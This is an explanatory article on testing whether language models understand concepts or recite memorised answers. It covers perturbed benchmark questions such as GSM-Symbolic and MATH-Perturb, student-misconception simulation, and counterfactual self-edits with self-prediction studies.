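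Random choice is a weak baseline, and another student is a more useful comparison because students who get a question wrong don't all choose the same distractor. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. A student picked at random from those who got it wrong has a 46% chance (30/65) of having chosen the most common wrong answer. If that pattern is typical, the models chose the most common wrong answer at least as often as another student who got the question wrong would.

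The models resembled students less in how strongly they favoured each distractor. Across five of the models, the correlation between the probability a model gave each wrong letter and the share of students who chose it ranged from 0.28 to 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. With cloze scoring, it fell to between 0.13 and 0.18. The scoring method therefore affected the resemblance more than model size did.

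Similar mistakes don't show that a model holds the same beliefs as students. Both may choose an option because it repeats a phrase from the question or closely resembles the correct answer. A model may also have learned a common error from people who make it online. Different mistakes are equally weak evidence of different beliefs. GPT-5.2's trouble with the word "comoving" was unlike anything the students did, but it came from the wording rather than the physics.

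A tester can look for a misconception by checking whether the model's errors follow the same rule across several problems. A model that answers 12 for the truck and 2 for the adult on ice, and makes the same mistake with two boats, is behaving like a student who thinks equal forces cause equal accelerations. A single answer of 12 might only mean the model copied a number from the question.

### Answering as someone with a misconception

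Yeltekin also told each model to assume a stated misconception and choose the answer it leads to. Opus 5 did so on 96.7% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.0%. Qwen3-coder, a model specialised in programming, did so on 45.0% and gave the correct answer to most of the rest. In its written reasoning, it starts from the misconception and then switches to solving the problem.

A model could score about 67% on this task by deliberately choosing wrong answers at random. Half of the questions were true/false, so any wrong answer to them counted as following the misconception, and a random wrong answer to a four-option question would count at least a third of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above this baseline, but Qwen2.5-14B scored below it, at 61.7%. Scoring the four-option questions separately would show more clearly which models had applied the misconception.

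Playing a student with a misconception is harder to sustain through a conversation. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer, then to respond to a teacher. One such student calculates 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher either addressed that mistake, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. A student who really had the misconception should change to the correct answer, 57, mainly when the teacher addresses that mistake.

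Do and colleagues measured this with

selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after targeted, mismatched and generic feedback. A score near 0 means that the content of the feedback hardly matters. In May 2026, they reported scores close to 0 for seven open models. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 91% of cases after targeted feedback, 89% after mismatched feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. It was apparently solving the problem again whenever the teacher objected.

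The models had a harder task than Yeltekin's, because the prompt gave them only the wrong answer and they had to infer the misconception. Real students might also correct a careless slip after any feedback. But the scores don't show that the models were incapable of the task. When Do and colleagues trained models on examples of students who changed their minds only when the feedback addressed their mistake, scores rose by as much as 0.56. A model that can explain where 63 comes from, but switches to 57 as soon as a teacher objects, may understand subtraction and just be following its training to give correct answers.

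## Rewording the question so that the answer stays or changes

A model may know the answer to the truck question only in its usual wording. To find out, the tester rewords the question. Some edits keep the answer the same, such as changing "truck" to "lorry", which leaves the forces equal. Other edits are just as small but make a different option correct, such as asking about acceleration instead of force.

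A tester needs both answer-preserving and answer-changing edits. A model that answers "both the same" for any collision will pass every answer-preserving edit. Answer-changing edits detect that model, but a model that switches from its usual answer whenever the wording is unfamiliar can pass some of them by luck. Answer-preserving edits detect this second model because it switches when the correct answer hasn't changed.

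### Five wordings of the truck question

Suppose again that the car accelerates at 12 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s², and that the crash lasts 0.1 seconds. The car's velocity changes by 1.2 m/s and the truck's by 0.4 m/s. The change in momentum is mass times change in velocity, which is 1,200 kg·m/s for both vehicles, in opposite directions.

The tester can therefore make a different option correct by changing a word or two in the question. The options are still (A) the truck, (B) the car, (C) both the same and (D) it depends on which was faster.

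| Which vehicle experiences… | Memoriser | Reacts to any change | Keyword matcher | Has the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the larger force? (original) | C | C | C | C |
| more force during the crash? | C | B | C | C |
| the larger acceleration? | C | B | B | B |
| the smaller change in velocity? | C | B | B | A |
| the larger change in momentum? | C | B | A | C |

The memoriser responds to the truck and the car with the answer it memorised. The keyword matcher has learned that "force" goes with "the same", "acceleration" and "velocity" with the lighter vehicle, and "momentum" with the heavier one. It ignores the word "smaller". Both get three of the five right, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, and only the model that understands the concept gets all five. This is a reason to report the group score as well.

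The momentum question is useful because a technical term changes but the answer doesn't. Without it, a model could do well by changing its answer whenever a technical term changes.

### Paraphrases

A steady average score can hide many changed answers. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) tested four open models that answer questions about sound recordings. They kept the recordings the same and worded each question in seven ways. On one benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 74.1%, but it answered only 65% of the questions correctly in all seven wordings. Across all four models and three benchmarks, two wordings of a question got the same answer between 79% and 90% of the time. The models ran without randomness, so the wording must have caused the differences.

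Rewording the options had a much larger effect. With reworded wrong options, Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on the same benchmark ranged from 27% to 63%. With a reworded correct option, it reached 78%. The new options averaged 6.1 words instead of 4.3, and López and colleagues suspect that the models tend to choose long options. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the longest option least often and was the least affected by reworded wrong options, which supports their explanation.

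To test whether a model understands a paraphrase, a tester should therefore reword the question and keep the answer options the same. The models tested were fairly small, and larger ones may answer more consistently.

### Changed names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind uses arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (October 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular public collection, into templates. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys, and the model must work out how many balls there are. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions that keep the answer sensible. The researchers generated 50 new problems from each template, for 5,000 in all.

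Changing the names in a math problem doesn't affect the answer, while changing the numbers gives a new answer by the same method. A model that has learned the method should therefore do equally well when the numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models with these changes, and also added an irrelevant statement to each problem.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
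|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |

Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason formally. But the strongest models lost little or nothing in the second column, so that part of the evidence comes mostly from small models.

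Some of the evidence about small models is also doubtful. The paper's table gives the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B the same score on the new problems, 74.6%, although they differed by 13 points on the originals. The two versions of Gemma 7B also match, at 25.6%, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. These look like copying errors, which may explain Gemma 7B's apparent loss of 24 points.

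Critics also questioned the statistics. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that 100 original problems are a small sample. A model that solves 88 of them could have a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, and Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new problems is within that range. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since accepted that the drops in accuracy they reported are not statistically significant under these critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions.

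The new numbers were also larger. In the toy problem, the template's totals run from 100 to 500, while the original total was 62. ICLR Blogposts estimates that, for this one template, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. The model's score fell by 5.9 points overall.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test with 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each original problem its own level of difficulty, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only eight models had a statistically significant drop, and in four of them the drop was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers in the problems. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because a test with only 100 original problems could easily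 miss a small one.

The remaining losses seem to have had several causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so it could apparently set up the problems but not calculate reliably. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had lost track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on familiar patterns. All three explanations are guesses based on the models' behaviour, and all 20 models are now old.

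### Irrelevant sentences

Adding irrelevant statements lowered accuracy far more than changing names and numbers did. In one problem by Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points across the whole set. Some models did no better even when they were shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement.

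These results depend on whether the statements really are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, scores fell by about as much as in 2024. But on the 117 problems where GPT-5.5 judged that the statement could not reasonably affect the answer, scores fell by only 0 to 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

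Some of the rejected statements do affect the answer. One says that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", so a person who ignored it would get the score wrong.

The drops shrank because of the choice of statements, not because models improved, since GPT-4o's drop shrank in the same way as those of the newer models. But using GPT-5.5 to choose the statements could have hidden real failures. A model that tends to act on irrelevant details may also judge them relevant, and the filter would then remove the problems that models get wrong. Opus 4.6 also judged the statements and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the losses were still indistinguishable from zero on the statements it kept. Human judgements of relevance would be a better standard.

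At least one of the errors from 2024 is hard to excuse as a reasonable reading of the problem. The problem lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

For the truck question, the extra sentence should be tempting but leave the correct answer unchanged. "The truck had just been washed" would mislead nobody. "The truck's engine was off" is better, since ChatGPT-3.5 once reasoned that the forces were unequal because the engine was dead. "The truck was carrying 500 kg of sand" is also good, because it seems to call for a calculation, but the forces are equal whatever the truck weighs.

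### Small edits that change the answer

Answer-changing edits became a standard method before today's chatbots existed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made small edits to questions from ten public datasets, usually to change the answer. One item pairs photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. In another item, an astronaut followed a normal career progression once NASA had picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.

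Researchers edited test questions because datasets contain accidental patterns that models can exploit. In one reading exam, for example, "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many". An edited question keeps most of the original wording, along with any such pattern, but has a different answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions. Balepur and Rudinger applied the same idea in 820 paired questions, on topics such as sun and rain, to detect models that use only the answer options.

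Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits because a particular model gets them wrong, since the test would then measure that model's quirks. They warn that a test made of edited questions can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it understands. The work is manageable, since for many of the datasets one person could write about 1,000 edited questions in a week.

### Altered stories and famous puzzles

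Early in 2023, Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of theory of mind about as well as nine-year-old children. In a typical test, the model reads about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside the bag. To pass, the model has to answer that she believes the bag contains chocolate, not popcorn.

Ullman altered false-belief stories like this one in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and no longer has a false belief. Models that had passed the original tests failed on variations like this. A model that had learned that the person in such a story is always mistaken would fail in the same way.

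The models may have failed for another reason. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models failed. Often, the models didn't infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still be able to reason about beliefs.

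Rewording a story can lead models to answer incorrectly even when the false belief remains. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 and other large models answered correctly on a well-known story about what one person thinks another believes, but not always on reworded versions. It also warns that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the classic stories in training.

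Famous puzzles are also useful because a model has almost certainly seen them with their solutions. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers to let her swap to the other closed door. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. Now suppose the contestant wants a goat. Her first choice hides a goat two times out of three, so she should keep it. A model that advises her to swap is probably reciting the solution to the original puzzle.

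*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a benchmark that changes a key condition of simple problems in this way and reports that models recited solutions instead of working them out.

People also miss altered details. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two because they don't notice that Moses has replaced Noah, though they may know the story well. A newer model may also pass an altered puzzle because it has read about it. Stories with transparent containers, for example, have been in print since 2023. Testers should write new alterations and mix them with unaltered puzzles, so that a model can't succeed by expecting a trick.

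### Changing the rules

An edit can also replace a rule that people usually take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 such tasks, including adding numbers in base 9, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and writing programs in a made-up version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 = 62. The procedure in base 9 is the same except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, and the sum is 63.

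Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models beat chance on most of the tasks with altered rules but consistently did worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules.

A model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a much easier question about it. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that says 20 comes after 18 has grasped the rule, at least on the surface, so a wrong sum needs another explanation.

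A tester can do the same with the truck by imagining a world where each body pushes with a force proportional to its own mass. The truck then pushes the car three times as hard as the car pushes the truck, so the car experiences the larger force and B is correct. The check could be whether a 2 kg ball or a 1 kg ball pushes harder. But a model that answers C may know the real law well and be unable to set it aside, so this version tests flexibility more than understanding of Newton's third law.

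### Edits that make the old method fail

Most edits of mathematics problems change the numbers but not the method needed to solve them. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes edits that require a different method. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edits, one simple and one hard, for each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Both edits are small and change the answer, but the original method still works after the simple edit and fails after the hard one.

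In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit side by side is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. When the three sit side by side, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

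| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple edits hardly affected the three reasoning models at the top. This was an improvement over an earlier study of altered MATH problems, in which GPT-4 was the best model and models lost 58% to 80% of their original accuracy.

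Simple edits can still expose memorisation clearly. MATH has a training set, which developers may use to train models, and a separate test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set and 5.2% of those from the test set. After the simple edits, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. By contrast, o1-mini's scores on the two sets of originals differed by less than a percentage point.

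The drop on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret, because those problems are meant to need more advanced mathematics. Some edits raise the degree of a polynomial, and others use numbers too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to hard edits where it had solved an easier version, and attributed eight (40%) to memorisation. In one, the original problem was to find all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the edited problem was to find only the smallest. o1-mini found the right value, 10, but also gave 13. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even so, a large part of the drop probably comes from harder mathematics.

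A wrong answer can also suggest recall if it was correct for the original question. If a model answers C when the truck question asks about acceleration, it may have recalled the original, whereas A would suggest a different cause. For 15 of the 18 models Huang and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the original answer. The three exceptions, o1-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, were among the strongest and made fewer other errors. This check can miss some recall, though, because a model may apply the old method to the new numbers and reach a new wrong answer.

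Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the table is no guide to how current ones handle hard edits.

### Checking that the edit is fair

An edited problem may be harder just because it takes more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened some problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to work out the cost of a 60-minute call. The longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes. The original takes four calculations and the longer version takes seven. A model that gets each calculation right 95% of the time would solve the original 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and the longer version 70% of the time (0.95⁷), even if it understood both equally well. Phi-3.5-mini's average fell from 82% to 65% when the problems gained one condition, while GPT-4o's fell by only a point.

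To separate difficulty from familiarity, the tester can make the same edit in a setting that no textbook uses, such as two canoes of different mass pushing off from each other. Suppose a model gets these scores over many such pairs of questions.

| Question asks about | Famous setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 95% | 90% |
| Acceleration | 70% | 88% |

Acceleration is only 2 points harder than force in the new setting, but 25 points harder in the famous one. The difficulty of acceleration can't explain the other 23 points, so they probably come from the model repeating an answer it memorized. If it had scored about 70% on acceleration in both settings, the difficulty of acceleration would be the more likely explanation.

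Students who have taken a mechanics course should answer the same four sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models did when only the names changed, but they don't report testing any schoolchildren. A reply in ICLR Blogposts argues that people also miscopy numbers and make arithmetic mistakes, so some variation is normal, but only a comparison group could show how much.

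The tester should also check that the model noticed the edit. In a separate conversation, the tester can show it the edited question and ask which quantity it has to compare. If the model answers "force" when the question is about acceleration, it has misread the question, and its answer in the main test is little evidence of whether it understands the physics. If it answers "acceleration" but chose C in the main test, it can read the word but either didn't use it or doesn't know how acceleration depends on mass. The canoe question can help the tester decide which of these explanations is right.

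Even a model that passes the check may have overlooked the word when it answered, just as a person can miss "Moses" and still read the name correctly when someone points to it. If the model's written reasoning restates the question with "force" in place of "acceleration", the model has probably reverted to the familiar version. It may also notice the change and take it for a mistake, as GPT-5-mini did when it concluded that the examiner must have meant a better-known problem. To address this, the tester can state in the prompt that the question is worded as intended, and should add the same sentence to the unedited questions.

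## Asking the model to make the edit itself

The tester can also ask the model to edit the question. Suppose the model answered C, "both the same", to the truck question. The tester asks it to change the question as little as possible so that B, "the car", becomes correct. One good edit replaces "larger force" with "larger acceleration". The tester then gives the edited question to the same model in a fresh conversation. Researchers call the edited question a self-generated counterfactual, because the model describes a case where its answer would be different.

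To write the edit itself, the model has to work out which of the many details in the question the answer depends on, rather than just react to the word "acceleration" in the tester's edit. The tester can also have the model make a different answer correct. For A, the model could change the question to one about the smaller acceleration. For D, "it depends on which was faster", it could change the question to which vehicle travelled further in the last second before the crash.

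### Judging the edit by the truth or by the model's later answer

The tester can count the edit as a success if B is the correct answer to the new question. This tests whether the model understands the concept, and someone who knows physics has to check the answer. The tester can instead count the edit as a success if the model later chooses B. This tests self-prediction, meaning whether the model can tell how it would answer a question before being asked it.

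An edit can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose one model changes the question to one about acceleration, while another keeps the question about force and makes the truck ten times heavier.

| Edit meant to make B correct | Later answer | Correct by the physics | Predicts the later answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about acceleration | B | Yes | Yes | The model knows which detail matters and uses it |
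| Asks about acceleration | C | Yes | No | The model knows which detail matters but falls back on the familiar answer |
| Makes the truck 30,000 kg | B | No | Yes | The model believes that a large enough difference in mass makes the forces unequal |
| Makes the truck 30,000 kg | C | No | No | The model gives the right answer without knowing what it depends on |

Most studies report only whether the edit led to the target answer, a measure some call validity and others call faithfulness. The third row would count as a success by this measure, even though the model has the physics wrong.

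An example prompt in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The model reads "An animal is running outside" and must say whether it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model answers yes, which is wrong, because the animal could be a horse. Asked for an edit that would change its answer, it turns the animal into a cat, and then answers no. The model correctly predicted that the edit would change its answer, but the correct answer was also no before the edit.

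### Limiting what the model may change

A model can make answer B correct without using any physics by changing the question to ask which vehicle is lighter. That edit is short and correct, so the tester has to say which parts of the question the model may change. If the model has to keep the phrase "experiences the larger", it can change only the quantity or the facts of the crash.

The tester can also ask for an impossible edit, such as making B correct by changing only the masses and speeds. The forces are equal whatever the masses and speeds, so the model should reply that no such edit exists. A model that refuses every difficult request would also pass this test, so the tester needs a matching request that is possible. For example, if the question asks about acceleration, the model can make A correct by making the truck lighter than the car.

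### The box that should have weighed 25 pounds

Few published experiments let a reader judge an edit by both standards. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) includes an example that does, based on a problem from GSM8K. Ken pours jelly beans into a box until it weighs 2 pounds, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 pounds.

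The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. If the starting weight is s, the final weight is

2 × (3s + 2) = 6s + 4

so a start of 3 pounds gives 22. To reach 25, the model needed a start of 3.5 pounds. When it received its own revised problem as a new question, it answered 26.

The edit failed by both standards, since the true answer was 22 and the model's answer was 26. The 26 was an arithmetic error, so even a correct edit might have failed by the standard of the model's own answer. The prompt told the model to give only a number, and such errors are more likely without written working. However, the model could have reached the target of 25 simply by having Ken add 9 more pounds of sweets at the end. The same method works for every mathematics problem in the study, because the target was always the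 model's first answer plus a number from 1 to 10.

### Results by task, and the need for a fresh conversation

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on six sets of questions. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are all now old. The table shows the median share of edits after which a model gave the target answer.

| Task | Fresh conversation | Earlier conversation in view |
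|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 94% | 86% |
| Should this person get the loan, treatment, etc.? | 84% | 67% |
| Is this tweet about finance optimistic, pessimistic or neutral? | 82% | 94% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 72% | 86% |
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | 53% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 4% | 54% |

The mathematics score probably rose so much, from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small, because the earlier conversation contained the target number. A model that can't do the sum without writing out the steps can still repeat the 25 it was asked for. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that irrelevant information disturbs the models' mathematical reasoning, but copying the number would also explain it.

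Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had already warned that a model might give the new answer only because the request for it was still in the conversation. In one of their examples, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would reverse its decision, it changed the degree to computer science, and in a new session it accepted the applicant. Film reviews were the only one of four sets of questions on which Llama 2 and Mistral consistently made edits that changed their own answers, and Falcon did badly on all four.

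The high scores on film reviews are also less impressive than they look, because the models often rewrote much of the text. For Gemma 2 27B, the typical successful edit changed 72% of the review, measured by the characters added, deleted or replaced. Replacing a hostile review with a glowing one shows that a model can write both kinds, but it doesn't show which words the model's first answer depended on.

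### Edits that overshoot and edits that fall short

To learn what a model's answer depends on, the tester needs the smallest edit to the question that changes the answer. Checking that an edit is the smallest requires knowing how the model would answer after every smaller one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) made this possible by using questions with few details. In one set, the model sees only a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 possible people, and the researchers asked the model about all of them. They did the same for 1,600 houses, with a price threshold of $1.5 million, and for 1,936 patients who might have heart disease.

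They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance, which expresses each change as a share of the range that the feature can cover and averages these shares:

distance = (1/p) × Σ (change in a feature / range of that feature)

where p is the number of features. Suppose that a model says a 25-year-old with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000, and that the nearest person for whom it says more is a 30-year-old with the same degree. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the smallest successful edit has a distance of (5/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.03. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, one level higher, the distance is (20/79 + 1/23)/2 ≈ 0.15. The edit changes the answer but overshoots by about 0.12.

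Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They asked each model for an edit of any size and then separately for the smallest possible edit, explaining how they would measure the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models, with overshoot calculated only from the edits that worked.

| Data | Any edit: worked | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: worked | Smallest edit: overshoot |
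|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any edit, their edits nearly always changed their answer but were much larger than needed. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the models had to make the smallest edit that would change their answer, most of their edits were too small to change it. The few that worked often began with an input already close to the point where the answer changes, so they overshot only a little.

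The request itself makes some failures likely, because a model that made an unbiased guess at the position of its own boundary and aimed right at it would fall short on about half of its edits. On the income data, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 2 27B succeeded about half the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 67% of the time, so their results are compatible with an unbiased but imprecise guess. The other three models succeeded only 10% to 15% of the time. On house prices, every model succeeded less than half the time, and the best, o3, reached 40%, so the models' edits were consistently too small.

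Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits failed because the models' answers were too unstable to have a clear boundary. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the edits that had failed also failed in all 50 versions. Poor arithmetic can't explain the stronger models' failures either. When o3 was given a house and asked which of four others was closest to it, it was right every time.

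The models seem not to have predicted how they would answer. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason, compared distances and considered what makes houses expensive, but never explicitly predicted its own answer. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that included this prediction, its success rate on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%, and its predictions were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training puts little pressure on models to learn how they would behave in another conversation.

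People might not do much better. Someone who thinks that a 5,000-square-foot house costs more than $1.5 million may not know what size would change their mind. Mayne and colleagues don't report testing people.

### Asking for reasons before the edit

A tester might get better edits by asking the model which words its answer depended on, then telling it to change only those. In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues reported testing this on ten Llama and Qwen models, using film reviews and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Human annotators had marked the words that supported each correct answer, so the researchers could count how many of a model's changes fell on those words.

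Of three ways of prompting, asking for reasons produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the edits that best matched the human annotations, also in 15 of 20. Compared with the basic prompt, it raised the share of edits that changed the model's answer in 11 of the 20 cases and lowered it in nine. These figures only partly support the claim by Kalyvas and colleagues that asking for reasons made the edits less faithful, meaning less likely to change the model's answer. The share did fall for every Qwen model with 14 billion parameters or more, on both tasks. For the largest Qwen model, it fell from 94% to 83% on film reviews.

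Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking the model for reasons, but the median success rate did not rise on any of their six tasks. The largest drops were from 84% to 47% on decisions about people and from 53% to 37% on income. However, when they asked for reasons, they also told the model to keep its changes to a minimum, which they hadn't done in the basic prompt. That instruction may have caused some of the drop, since a similar one sharply lowered success rates in tests by Mayne and colleagues.

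### Whether larger models do better

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Kalyvas and colleagues found that, with the basic prompt, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in the number of parameters.

| Model | Film reviews | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
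| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

The 12 points are an average over a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. On film reviews, the Llama models gained 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters but only 2 points between 8 and 70 billion, although each increase in size is about three doublings.

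Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones in the table by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, although they write that smaller models tend to do better. The table has 18 comparisons between a small and a larger model of the same family. The larger model did better in 12, the smaller did better in five, and one was a tie. One of the 12 means little, because the small Gemma model produced almost no edits on the income task. The larger Llama model did better in all six of its comparisons, while the larger Mistral did better in only two. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, where every model had at least 27 billion parameters, stronger models had no clear advantage.

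These results may arise because size helps a model mainly with the basic parts of the task, such as following the instructions and writing a coherent edit. Once a model can do these, being larger doesn't seem to help it locate its own boundary. A second study led by Mayne, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It had 18 models explain their answers, then checked whether the explanations helped other models predict how the explaining model would answer a similar question. Explanations from larger Qwen models were more helpful, but there was no clear trend with size among the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models.

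Success on film reviews may not require self-prediction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy point out that if a model imitates people well enough, both when it answers and when it edits, its answers will be consistent with its edits. A model that has learned that people read "dull" as negative and "engaging" as positive can swap the words and correctly classify the result. The same would hold for the truck question. A model that has learned physics can write a question about acceleration and later answer B because B is correct, without having predicted its own answer.

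Self-prediction is still unreliable in newer models. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school mathematics problem that both correctly answered with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading passage to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when they showed each model the passage and asked whether it would change the model's answer, both said no. On a similar task, once the researchers corrected for how often each model's answers changed, some smaller models predicted these changes better than several of the strongest models did. The correction is needed because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could be right 95% of the time by always saying "no".

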